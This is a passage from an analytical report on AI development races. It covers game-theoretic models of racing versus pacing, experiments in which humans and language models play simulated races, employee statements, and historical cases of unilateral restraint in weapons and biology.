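A racing firm advances faster than a pacing one by 1 − *g*. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing, even after accounting for the risk of disaster, and they can't sustain pacing. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps its speed. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, universal racing and universal pacing are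 both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in a trust dilemma.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is 0.45 at any distance above the threshold. At *g* = 0.5 the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At *g* = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Safety progress helps here because firms sacrifice less growth by staying at a threshold that rises quickly, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that it could backfire by making a dangerous option more tempting. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gently with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

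### One path in numbers

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the middle region, α = 2, β = 1, the discount rate is 3 and *g* = 0.5. The hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold, so the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. These values are illustrative, and the units don't correspond to months or years.

The leader starts at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader moves at speed 0.5 and the follower at 1, so the gap closes after 0.2 units of time, when both firms and the threshold are at 0.30. Until then, the leader's profit stays level because its own progress raises it as much as the follower's lowers it. The leader's discounted profits over this period total 0.150 times its initial profit rate.

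The leader's payoff after that depends on the rival. If both now keep pace with the threshold, the payoff is 0.400 measured from the moment they meet, or 0.220 discounted to the start. If the rival races on and the leader has to join it, the payoff is 0.345 from that moment, or 0.189 discounted to the start.

| What the leader does | What the rival does after drawing level | Leader's total payoff |
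|---|---|---|
| Slows down, then keeps to the threshold | Keeps to the threshold | 0.370 |
| Races from the start | Never draws level | 0.345 |
| Slows down, then races | Races on | 0.340 |

Slowing down raises the leader's payoff by about 7% if the rival then holds back, and lowers it by about 1.5% if the rival doesn't. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will hold back is more than about 17%. The threshold was 50% in the one-shot trust dilemma with a lone racer's payoff of 2. If both firms race, the chance of disaster reaches 33% after half a unit of time and 80% after a whole unit.

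The experiment costs a firm little, partly because the race in this model never ends. A firm that gives up its lead earns less for a while, but no rival wins a decisive prize in the meantime, as one might under recursive self-improvement.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers have stronger models internally than the ones they release. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. A firm that abandons pacing can therefore race unseen for time *L* and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds.

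The rival threatens to race as soon as it finds out about the cheating. If the lag before it finds out is long, racing comes too late to take away the cheat's gains. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same values of α, β, *g* and the discount rate, but with a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
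| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

When the hazard is high enough, neither firm wants to leave the threshold, even if nobody would notice. When the hazard is moderate, a fairly small fall in it means that pacing can withstand much less secrecy.

In the 2013 model, by contrast, where teams chose their precautions only once, knowing rivals' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. Firms that can change speed can respond to a rival's sprint, and a firm that expects a response has less reason to sprint. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators from a body such as METR, which tests frontier models. The evaluators would have to tell rivals something about capability, because reporting only that a company had kept its own safety promises wouldn't shorten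 the lag before rivals learn of its progress.

### When catastrophe cancels out

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the second state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are:

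Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both. A state would rather lead than follow when the first expression is larger than the second, and subtracting one from the other removes *D*:

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*, or *V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

Suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 1, and the chance of alignment is 90%. Each state then wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds 1.11, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 10 or 10,000. But if the loss would be 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 12.2. Tan calls the range between 1.11 and 12.2 the suicide region. States in it deploy at an expected loss because following would expose them to the same danger without the prize. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000, the region extends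 to 112, because a worse catastrophe raises the prize needed to break even but not the prize at which states want to deploy first.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike preserves the peace, so only striking brings the harm of war. In the AI model, a state that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

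Fear can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals *D* times the difference between the state's own chance of alignment and its rival's. With *D* at 100, a state that puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 88% gains 2 by keeping the rival from going first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even a system that was worth nothing in itself. Tan finds this reasoning in the public arguments of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

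The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a state that waits will certainly see its rival deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that neither side gains or loses anything if nobody deploys. With *S* = 0, a state should now go first only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*]/π.

At *q* = 1 this is Tan's result. But with a 10% chance that the rival would also wait, the required prize rises from 1.11 to 2.2 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, to 12.2 if the loss is 1,000, and to 112 if it is 10,000. The size of the catastrophe matters again, and a small chance of mutual restraint is worth more when the catastrophe is larger.

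Tan says his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, in which states can still choose whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain.

A version of the cancellation also occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down. Slowing down does help if the firm is ahead, because the danger comes from its own model until the rival catches up. So the argument against acting alone is strongest for a developer that has no lead and doesn't expect to influence its rivals.

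Tan's remedies change what the leader gains or loses. A regulator could require a developer to post a bond before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without independent safety certification. In the example with *D* at 100, a bond of 20 that is forfeited if the system is misaligned would raise the required prize from 1.1 to 3.3. Matching the full social cost would take a bond of 2*D*, which Tan concedes nobody could post against a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize with the follower would instead reduce the leader's gain. In the same example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the prize for deployment to wait until it was worthwhile for both states together.

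Tan is also less confident than Fudenberg and Koh about transparency. Monitoring would calm the race as long as it showed that no rival was close to AGI. But a state that learned its rival was almost ready might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The prize for coming first creates this incentive to rush, so Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### Front-runners and laggards

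Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine whether a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be in a state's own interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Their model, in a preprint that has not yet had peer review, has four variables:

- the capability gap, or how far the front-runner is ahead
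- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which determines how far luck can overturn a lead

Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of finishing first, but a winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, while a winner that paused causes none. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still finish first, so "pausing" here means developing with full precautions, which is closer to a very careful race than to a permanent ban.

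In this model, the risk of catastrophe affects a state's choice between racing and pausing, because a state that pauses may still win, and then nobody faces that 15% risk. A front-runner would probably win without cutting corners, so racing would gain it little and put that win at risk. Racing offers much more to a laggard, which would probably lose a careful contest.

The table shows how large *C* must be before each state prefers to pause. It applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale).

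| Capability gap | Front-runner pauses if the laggard does | Laggard pauses if the front-runner does | Front-runner pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses even if the front-runner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If the states are level, both race when *C* is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. In between, they face a trust dilemma. A lead of 0.2 creates what Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If *C* is 2, the front-runner pauses although it knows that the laggard will race. Its chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but it accepts this because the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%. The laggard would also pause only if *C* were above 3.6.

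These thresholds fall if winning is worth less or luck matters more. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for level states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve the chance of winning.

A government would pause in every case in the table if it accepted the 15% figure and thought losing control was 20 times as bad as winning was good. Governments that race must therefore think the risk is lower or that losing control is less bad. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern has grown since 2023, and point to open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but we can't tell from them how leaders weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins.

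Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states already face a trust dilemma. As Roussel and colleagues summarise their case, a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only rational course for a state. Rendall and colleagues name the same two dangers and add that a state which starts a race may lose it. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into racing.

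In the table, states level in the race are in a trust dilemma only if both consider losing control more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on this condition. The dangers of war would strengthen their argument, but Roussel and colleagues' model leaves war out.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Three forces push companies to go fast in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan. He measures each by the reduction in danger that a lab would demand before accepting another month of delay. For three racing labs, the total is about 8.3% a month, in units of cumulative hazard:

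- 0.25% comes from discounting, since a lab prefers profits sooner.
- 0.50% comes from the hazard externality. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest.
- 7.5% comes from the contest for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

If the labs chose one speed together to maximize their joint value, the contest would not affect their choice, because some lab wins the prize at any common speed. Only the 0.25% would remain. In Gan's scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they choose one speed together, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If there is no contest but each lab still chooses for itself, they take 55 months and the chance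 is 12%.

Gan derives the 7.5% from assumptions, not from measurements of how companies behave. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that choice. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the total falls to 1.7% a month, of which about 1% comes from the contest. The share of the extra risk he attributes to the contest also depends on which force he removes first. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65% in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk one.

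In this model, one lab can lower the chance of catastrophe by holding back alone. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. However, the labs fix their research shares for the whole period, so a leader can't test its rivals' reaction as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

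Gan also finds that labs offset part of any gain in safety by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and no lab changed speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up, it would fall only to 66%. The research still lowers the risk, but most of the difference between 75% and 6% depends on speed. By the same reasoning, he expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, not to slow the labs.

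In Gan's model, labs would slow down if they all published every capability finding immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would advance all the others. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish, which the model doesn't include.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can punish a rival for racing only by racing too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state could instead threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They reason that a state would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival, whether the bid succeeded or the rival lost control of its system. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI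 Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

In the prisoner's dilemma table from the start, a lone racer gets 4, and mutual restraint gives each side 3. If the threatened sabotage would reduce the racer's payoff to 1 and has more than a one-in-three chance of success, racing alone averages less than 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. A state could then hold back without relying only on its rival's goodwill. A company can't use this remedy because it has no lawful way to disable a competitor's data centre.

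The main objection is that threats of this kind could start a war. A state may misjudge how close its rival is to a dangerous capability. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike might make them quick to act in a crisis. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a state can't deter a project it discovers only after the project has succeeded.

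Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this kind of deterrence would need careful maintenance. They recommend that states build data centres far from cities, allow rivals some view into them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. These measures would reduce the chance of a mistaken or uncontrolled strike. They would also require rivals to agree on what counts as a dangerous project and to let each other see their projects, which are among the hardest parts of an agreement to slow AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution.

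### Assumptions that change the answer

Many of the disagreements between these models come from a few assumptions, and changing just one can reverse the advice to a developer or a state.

| Assumption | Racing is the better choice if | Restraint is the better choice if | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's response | It will deploy whatever happens | It may also hold back | Tan, with the probability *q* added |
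| Danger compared with the growth gained by racing | The effective hazard is below the lower cutoff | It is above the upper cutoff, or between the two and the rival is likely to follow | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Speed of safety progress | Safety improves slowly, so waiting costs a lot of growth | Safety improves almost as fast as capability, and the hazard above the threshold is substantial | Fudenberg and Koh |
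| Visibility of internal progress | A rival could build a long lead in secret | Each side soon sees what the other has built | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Position in the race | The state is behind and would lose a careful contest | The state is well ahead and would probably win one | Roussel and colleagues |
| Trust in the rival's precautions | Each side thinks the other more careless | Each side thinks the other equally careful, and may wait | Tan |
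| Value of coming first | The winner takes nearly everything | The loser shares the prize, or a head start barely affects who wins | Tan; Gan; Roussel and colleagues |
| Sabotage | A lone racer can finish before others detect or stop it | Others can probably stop it without starting a war | Hendrycks and colleagues |

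## Experiments and surveys: what people choose and what they say they want

In most of these models, the case for holding back depends on how a rival would respond. Experimenters can observe such responses by paying people to play a simulated race, although the stakes are only a few pounds and the players don't run AI companies.

### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (a co-author of *To regulate or not*) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it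 averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. The risk came at the end, and only for a winner or for players who tied. A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

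These rules give the following average earnings for a race of nine rounds.

| Player's plan | Rival's plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

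In the two riskier versions, a pair who always play safe earn far more than a pair who never do. But a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who doesn't react, and it adds little risk. A pair can therefore stay safe only if each player expects the other to respond to an unsafe move with another unsafe move.

Participants played safe in 36% of their moves when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 44% when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants weren't. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they played unsafe. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, from a certain payment to one that could pay very little or a lot, but this choice didn't predict how they raced.

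The 10% version should be interpreted with some caution because Domingos and Han added it after seeing the first results. Also, 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After they adjusted for nationality and other personal traits, the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant.

The study's main conclusions come from unplanned analyses. In a roughly level race, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if the opponent had just played unsafe. A second statistical model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from reckless players being paired with each other.

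The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but this result is barely significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis excludes players' first moves. If a player's own last move was unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that laggards will race harder than front-runners, and the experiment gives that prediction only slight support.

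### When language models play

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

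Some models responded to the level of risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%, but GPT-5-nano played unsafe on 12% to 15% of moves at every risk level. People also varied more from one another than runs of the same model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical sequences of moves, people produced all eleven and Claude Opus 5 produced two.

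The models also did largely what the prompt suggested. Describing a company's executive as fond of risk instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions that required updating the state of the race. A simulated race between language models is therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave.

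### When everyone shares the loss

The AI dilemma assumes that a disaster would harm everyone, but in this race an unsafe winner harms only itself, and the rival keeps its own earnings. Researchers who study climate change have run experiments in which a disaster harms everyone.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, asked whether people would pay to prevent a loss to their whole group. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game, six players start with €40 each and have ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. Each player gives €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they haven't given. If it fails, they lose that money too, with a probability of 90%,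 50% or 10%.

A fair share is €20. At a 90% risk, a player whose five partners have each given €20 keeps €20 by doing the same, but only €4 on average by giving nothing. If the partners give nothing, giving is pointless because one player can't reach the target alone. This is a trust dilemma, but a mild one, because if a player must give either €20 or nothing and the group needs the contribution, giving is better whenever the player thinks the others are more than 11% likely to do their part. At a 10% risk there is no dilemma, since players who all keep their money have €36 each on average.

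Even at 90%, only about half the groups reached the target. The others fell just short, so their members had contributed most of what was needed and still faced the loss. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out that players can give early to show good faith, give a steady share, or wait and make up whatever is missing. Groups can fall short when several members wait for someone else to give the missing amount.

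Everyone in these groups knew the size of the danger and could afford to prevent it. A credible warning was not enough for half of the groups, but it did matter, because groups did worse when the risk was lower. Cooperation follows a similar pattern in a theoretical model by Santos and Pacheco (2011). It dies out when there is no risk of a shared loss, but a high risk makes it easier to sustain once enough players have begun to cooperate.

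The players also knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to avoid disaster. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises later experiments, reports that groups can coordinate well when they know the threshold for disaster, but that coordination collapses and disaster is almost certain when they don't. People still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

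A variant of the six-player game shows why uncertainty does so much harm. Suppose the target could be anything from €60 to €180, with every amount equally likely, and missing it still carries a 90% risk of loss. The six players would do best together by giving about €24 each, which leaves a 31% chance of missing the target. But an extra euro from one player lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, and the other five receive most of the benefit. If the players think only of themselves, they will give at most about €12 each and miss the target 88% of the time. With a known target of €120, a player who kept back the last few euros would expose the whole group to the risk of loss. Uncertainty removes that reason to pay and turns a trust dilemma into something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

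AI developers face an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a safe pace partly because both know where the threshold is. Research that located the threshold more precisely might therefore make restraint easier, even if it made no system safer.

In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups also did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders didn't change, but cooperative players were more willing to continue when the group fell behind. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics.

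That advice is harder to apply to AI. Generous players can make up for one who gives nothing to a common fund, but a developer that slows down can't cancel out the capability a rival builds. The agreement of the most reckless developer therefore matters much more in AI.

### A strategy game with a prize and a catastrophe

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* combines a large prize for the winner with a possible loss for everyone, which none of these experiments does. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

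Four teams represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. The teams divide their research effort between capability and safety, and take policy actions that they can keep secret. If a team deploys AI that could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

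No team delayed the final deployment because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research into capability. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or research secrets was among the most common events, so a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead even if its rivals' own research is slow.

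Agreements to slow down or to build the technology jointly were rare, and players often broke them. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources would not. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the technology, but military conflict never improved the outcome.

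Players did sometimes hold back earlier in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before the most advanced systems often prevented a catastrophe, and that the best results came when governments built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. In almost every game at least one team argued for safety, but that didn't guarantee a good ending.

Such a game is limited evidence about real companies. The three facilitators helped design it, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for the rest. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, so slow regulation is partly an assumption of the game. The finding that pauses prevent catastrophe partly reflects what the facilitators believed a pause would achieve.

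The players had other reasons to gamble. The rules gave each team its own conditions for victory, and nothing they did could hurt anyone outside the game. Someone who would never release a dangerous system in real life might do so on the last turn just to see what would happen. Even so, many players were well informed about the danger, and their concern didn't lead any team to delay at the last moment. The broken treaties also suggest where a real agreement would need inspection.

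### What employees ask for

Staff at frontier developers have careers and money at stake. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. By signing, senior people at competing companies have publicly told each other that they may need a way to slow down.

Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, which show different priorities. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government becomes involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the race deadly and writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thinks a US-supported effort is essential to the freedom of democratic countries.

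They also differ about what the extra time is for. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries that protection against misuse and loss of control will fall behind as new models appear every few weeks. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wants time to understand how AI changes society as a whole. A delay that satisfied Carroll might be much too short for Hughes, because a company can test its own models far sooner than anyone can observe their effects on society.

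The signatures don't show what AI researchers in general think, because the signatories chose to take part and we don't know how many colleagues declined or why. The request is also modest, since a person can want the option to slow down without wanting to use it now. Signing carries little risk when more than a thousand colleagues and several executives have signed too.

### Which dilemma do people seem to face?

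Telling a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma requires knowing what a developer would do if its rivals had already slowed down. Most statements about the pace of AI don't address this. The table lists three possible survey questions, with the answers expected under each of the two payoff tables at the start of this report.

| Question | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Would you rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced? | Yes | Yes |
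| If your rivals had provably slowed down, would you slow down too? | No | Yes |
| If your rivals were certain to race, would you race? | Yes | Yes |

Only the second question distinguishes the two games. *Pacing the Frontier* mainly answers the first, as would an opinion poll asking whether AI should develop more slowly. Even overwhelming support for a slower pace would be consistent with both games. Public polls are also limited because voters don't receive a developer's payoff from winning or decide when it releases a model.

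Schulman said he signed the statement partly because it helps create common knowledge, meaning that people share a concern and know that others share it. That could help in a trust dilemma, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

The experiments provide some evidence on the second question. People in the two-player race were more likely to play safe after their opponent had done so, and many groups in the climate game contributed nearly all the money needed to reach the target. Both results fit a trust dilemma. But the teams in *Intelligence Rising* that secretly broke their treaties behaved as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Frontier AI looks more like *Intelligence Rising*, which has a very large prize and a danger that players can't measure, than like the climate game, which has a known target and no winner.

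Planning for a prisoner's dilemma is therefore safer, at least until developers know more about where the danger begins. As Askell and colleagues observed, a change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the trust dilemma, so developers lose little by planning for the harder case if they turn out to face the easier one. Goodwill and public statements would still help, but developers would also need penalties for cheating, or safety methods that burden them so little that they would gain little by cheating.

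People's attitudes were a poor guide to their conduct in these studies. Players' choice of gamble didn't predict how they raced, and the strategy-game teams that praised safety cut corners on it. When the threshold for disaster is uncertain, players in climate experiments also tend to pledge less than their group's target requires and then give less than they pledged. In Pham and colleagues' analysis of data from races between human players, the opponent's last move was by far the most useful predictor of a player's next one, but predictions that used it were still only modestly better than chance.

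By the same reasoning, an employee's signature is weak evidence of what that person would do if a rival released a stronger model. A pledge to stop certain work once a given share of their counterparts at rival companies had done the same would be better evidence, because employees would be answering the second question in the table with something to lose.

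## Unilateral restraint in earlier technologies

The table compares six occasions when governments and scientists held back without waiting for a binding agreement. They had far more at stake than volunteers in a simulated race, who risk a few pounds.

| Who held back, and when | What they gave up | Did rivals follow? | Could others see cheating? | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | Offensive biological weapons | On paper only, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Rarely | Small |
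| Soviet Union, United States and Britain, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Yes, for nearly three years | Large tests, but not preparations for them | A Soviet head start when testing resumed |
| United States, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes, by treaty within two months | Yes | Small |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | No | Mostly | About 18 months of tests |
| United States, 1991 | Most tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons | Yes, after eight days | Barely | Small |
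| Biologists, 1974–75 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Partly | Some months of research |

### A renunciation and a secret programme

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, after his advisers concluded that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Britain had proposed a treaty that July to ban them worldwide. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which violated the treaty from the day the treaty came into force in 1975.

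The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990, Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so it didn't start as a response to a rival. But the United States had also made its own renunciation less believable. From 1965 to mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent told Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, says the deception may have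 strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. In his testimony, Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials and scientists that it didn't affect the Soviet decision. He adds that Soviet Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence because those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

Outsiders struggled to detect the violation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a major research institute defected to Britain. Even managers in Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, according to a paper from the National Defense University. After the defection, American and British leaders and officials pressed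 Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme, but they did not succeed, and Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed.

The United States itself lost little by renouncing biological weapons. Leitenberg found no Soviet delivery system that could carry such weapons to American territory beyond Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe, NATO forces there, and China. Countries that had no part in Nixon's decision therefore carried most of the risk of Soviet cheating.

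### Pauses in nuclear testing

Nuclear explosions are much easier to detect than laboratories. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had already planned, and the Soviet Union resumed its own. By early November all three had stopped, without a treaty or inspectors.

During the pause, countries could still prepare for tests. On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States tested underground within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until the following April. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.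 An AI developer that postponed a training run but kept improving its methods could return to the race just as suddenly.

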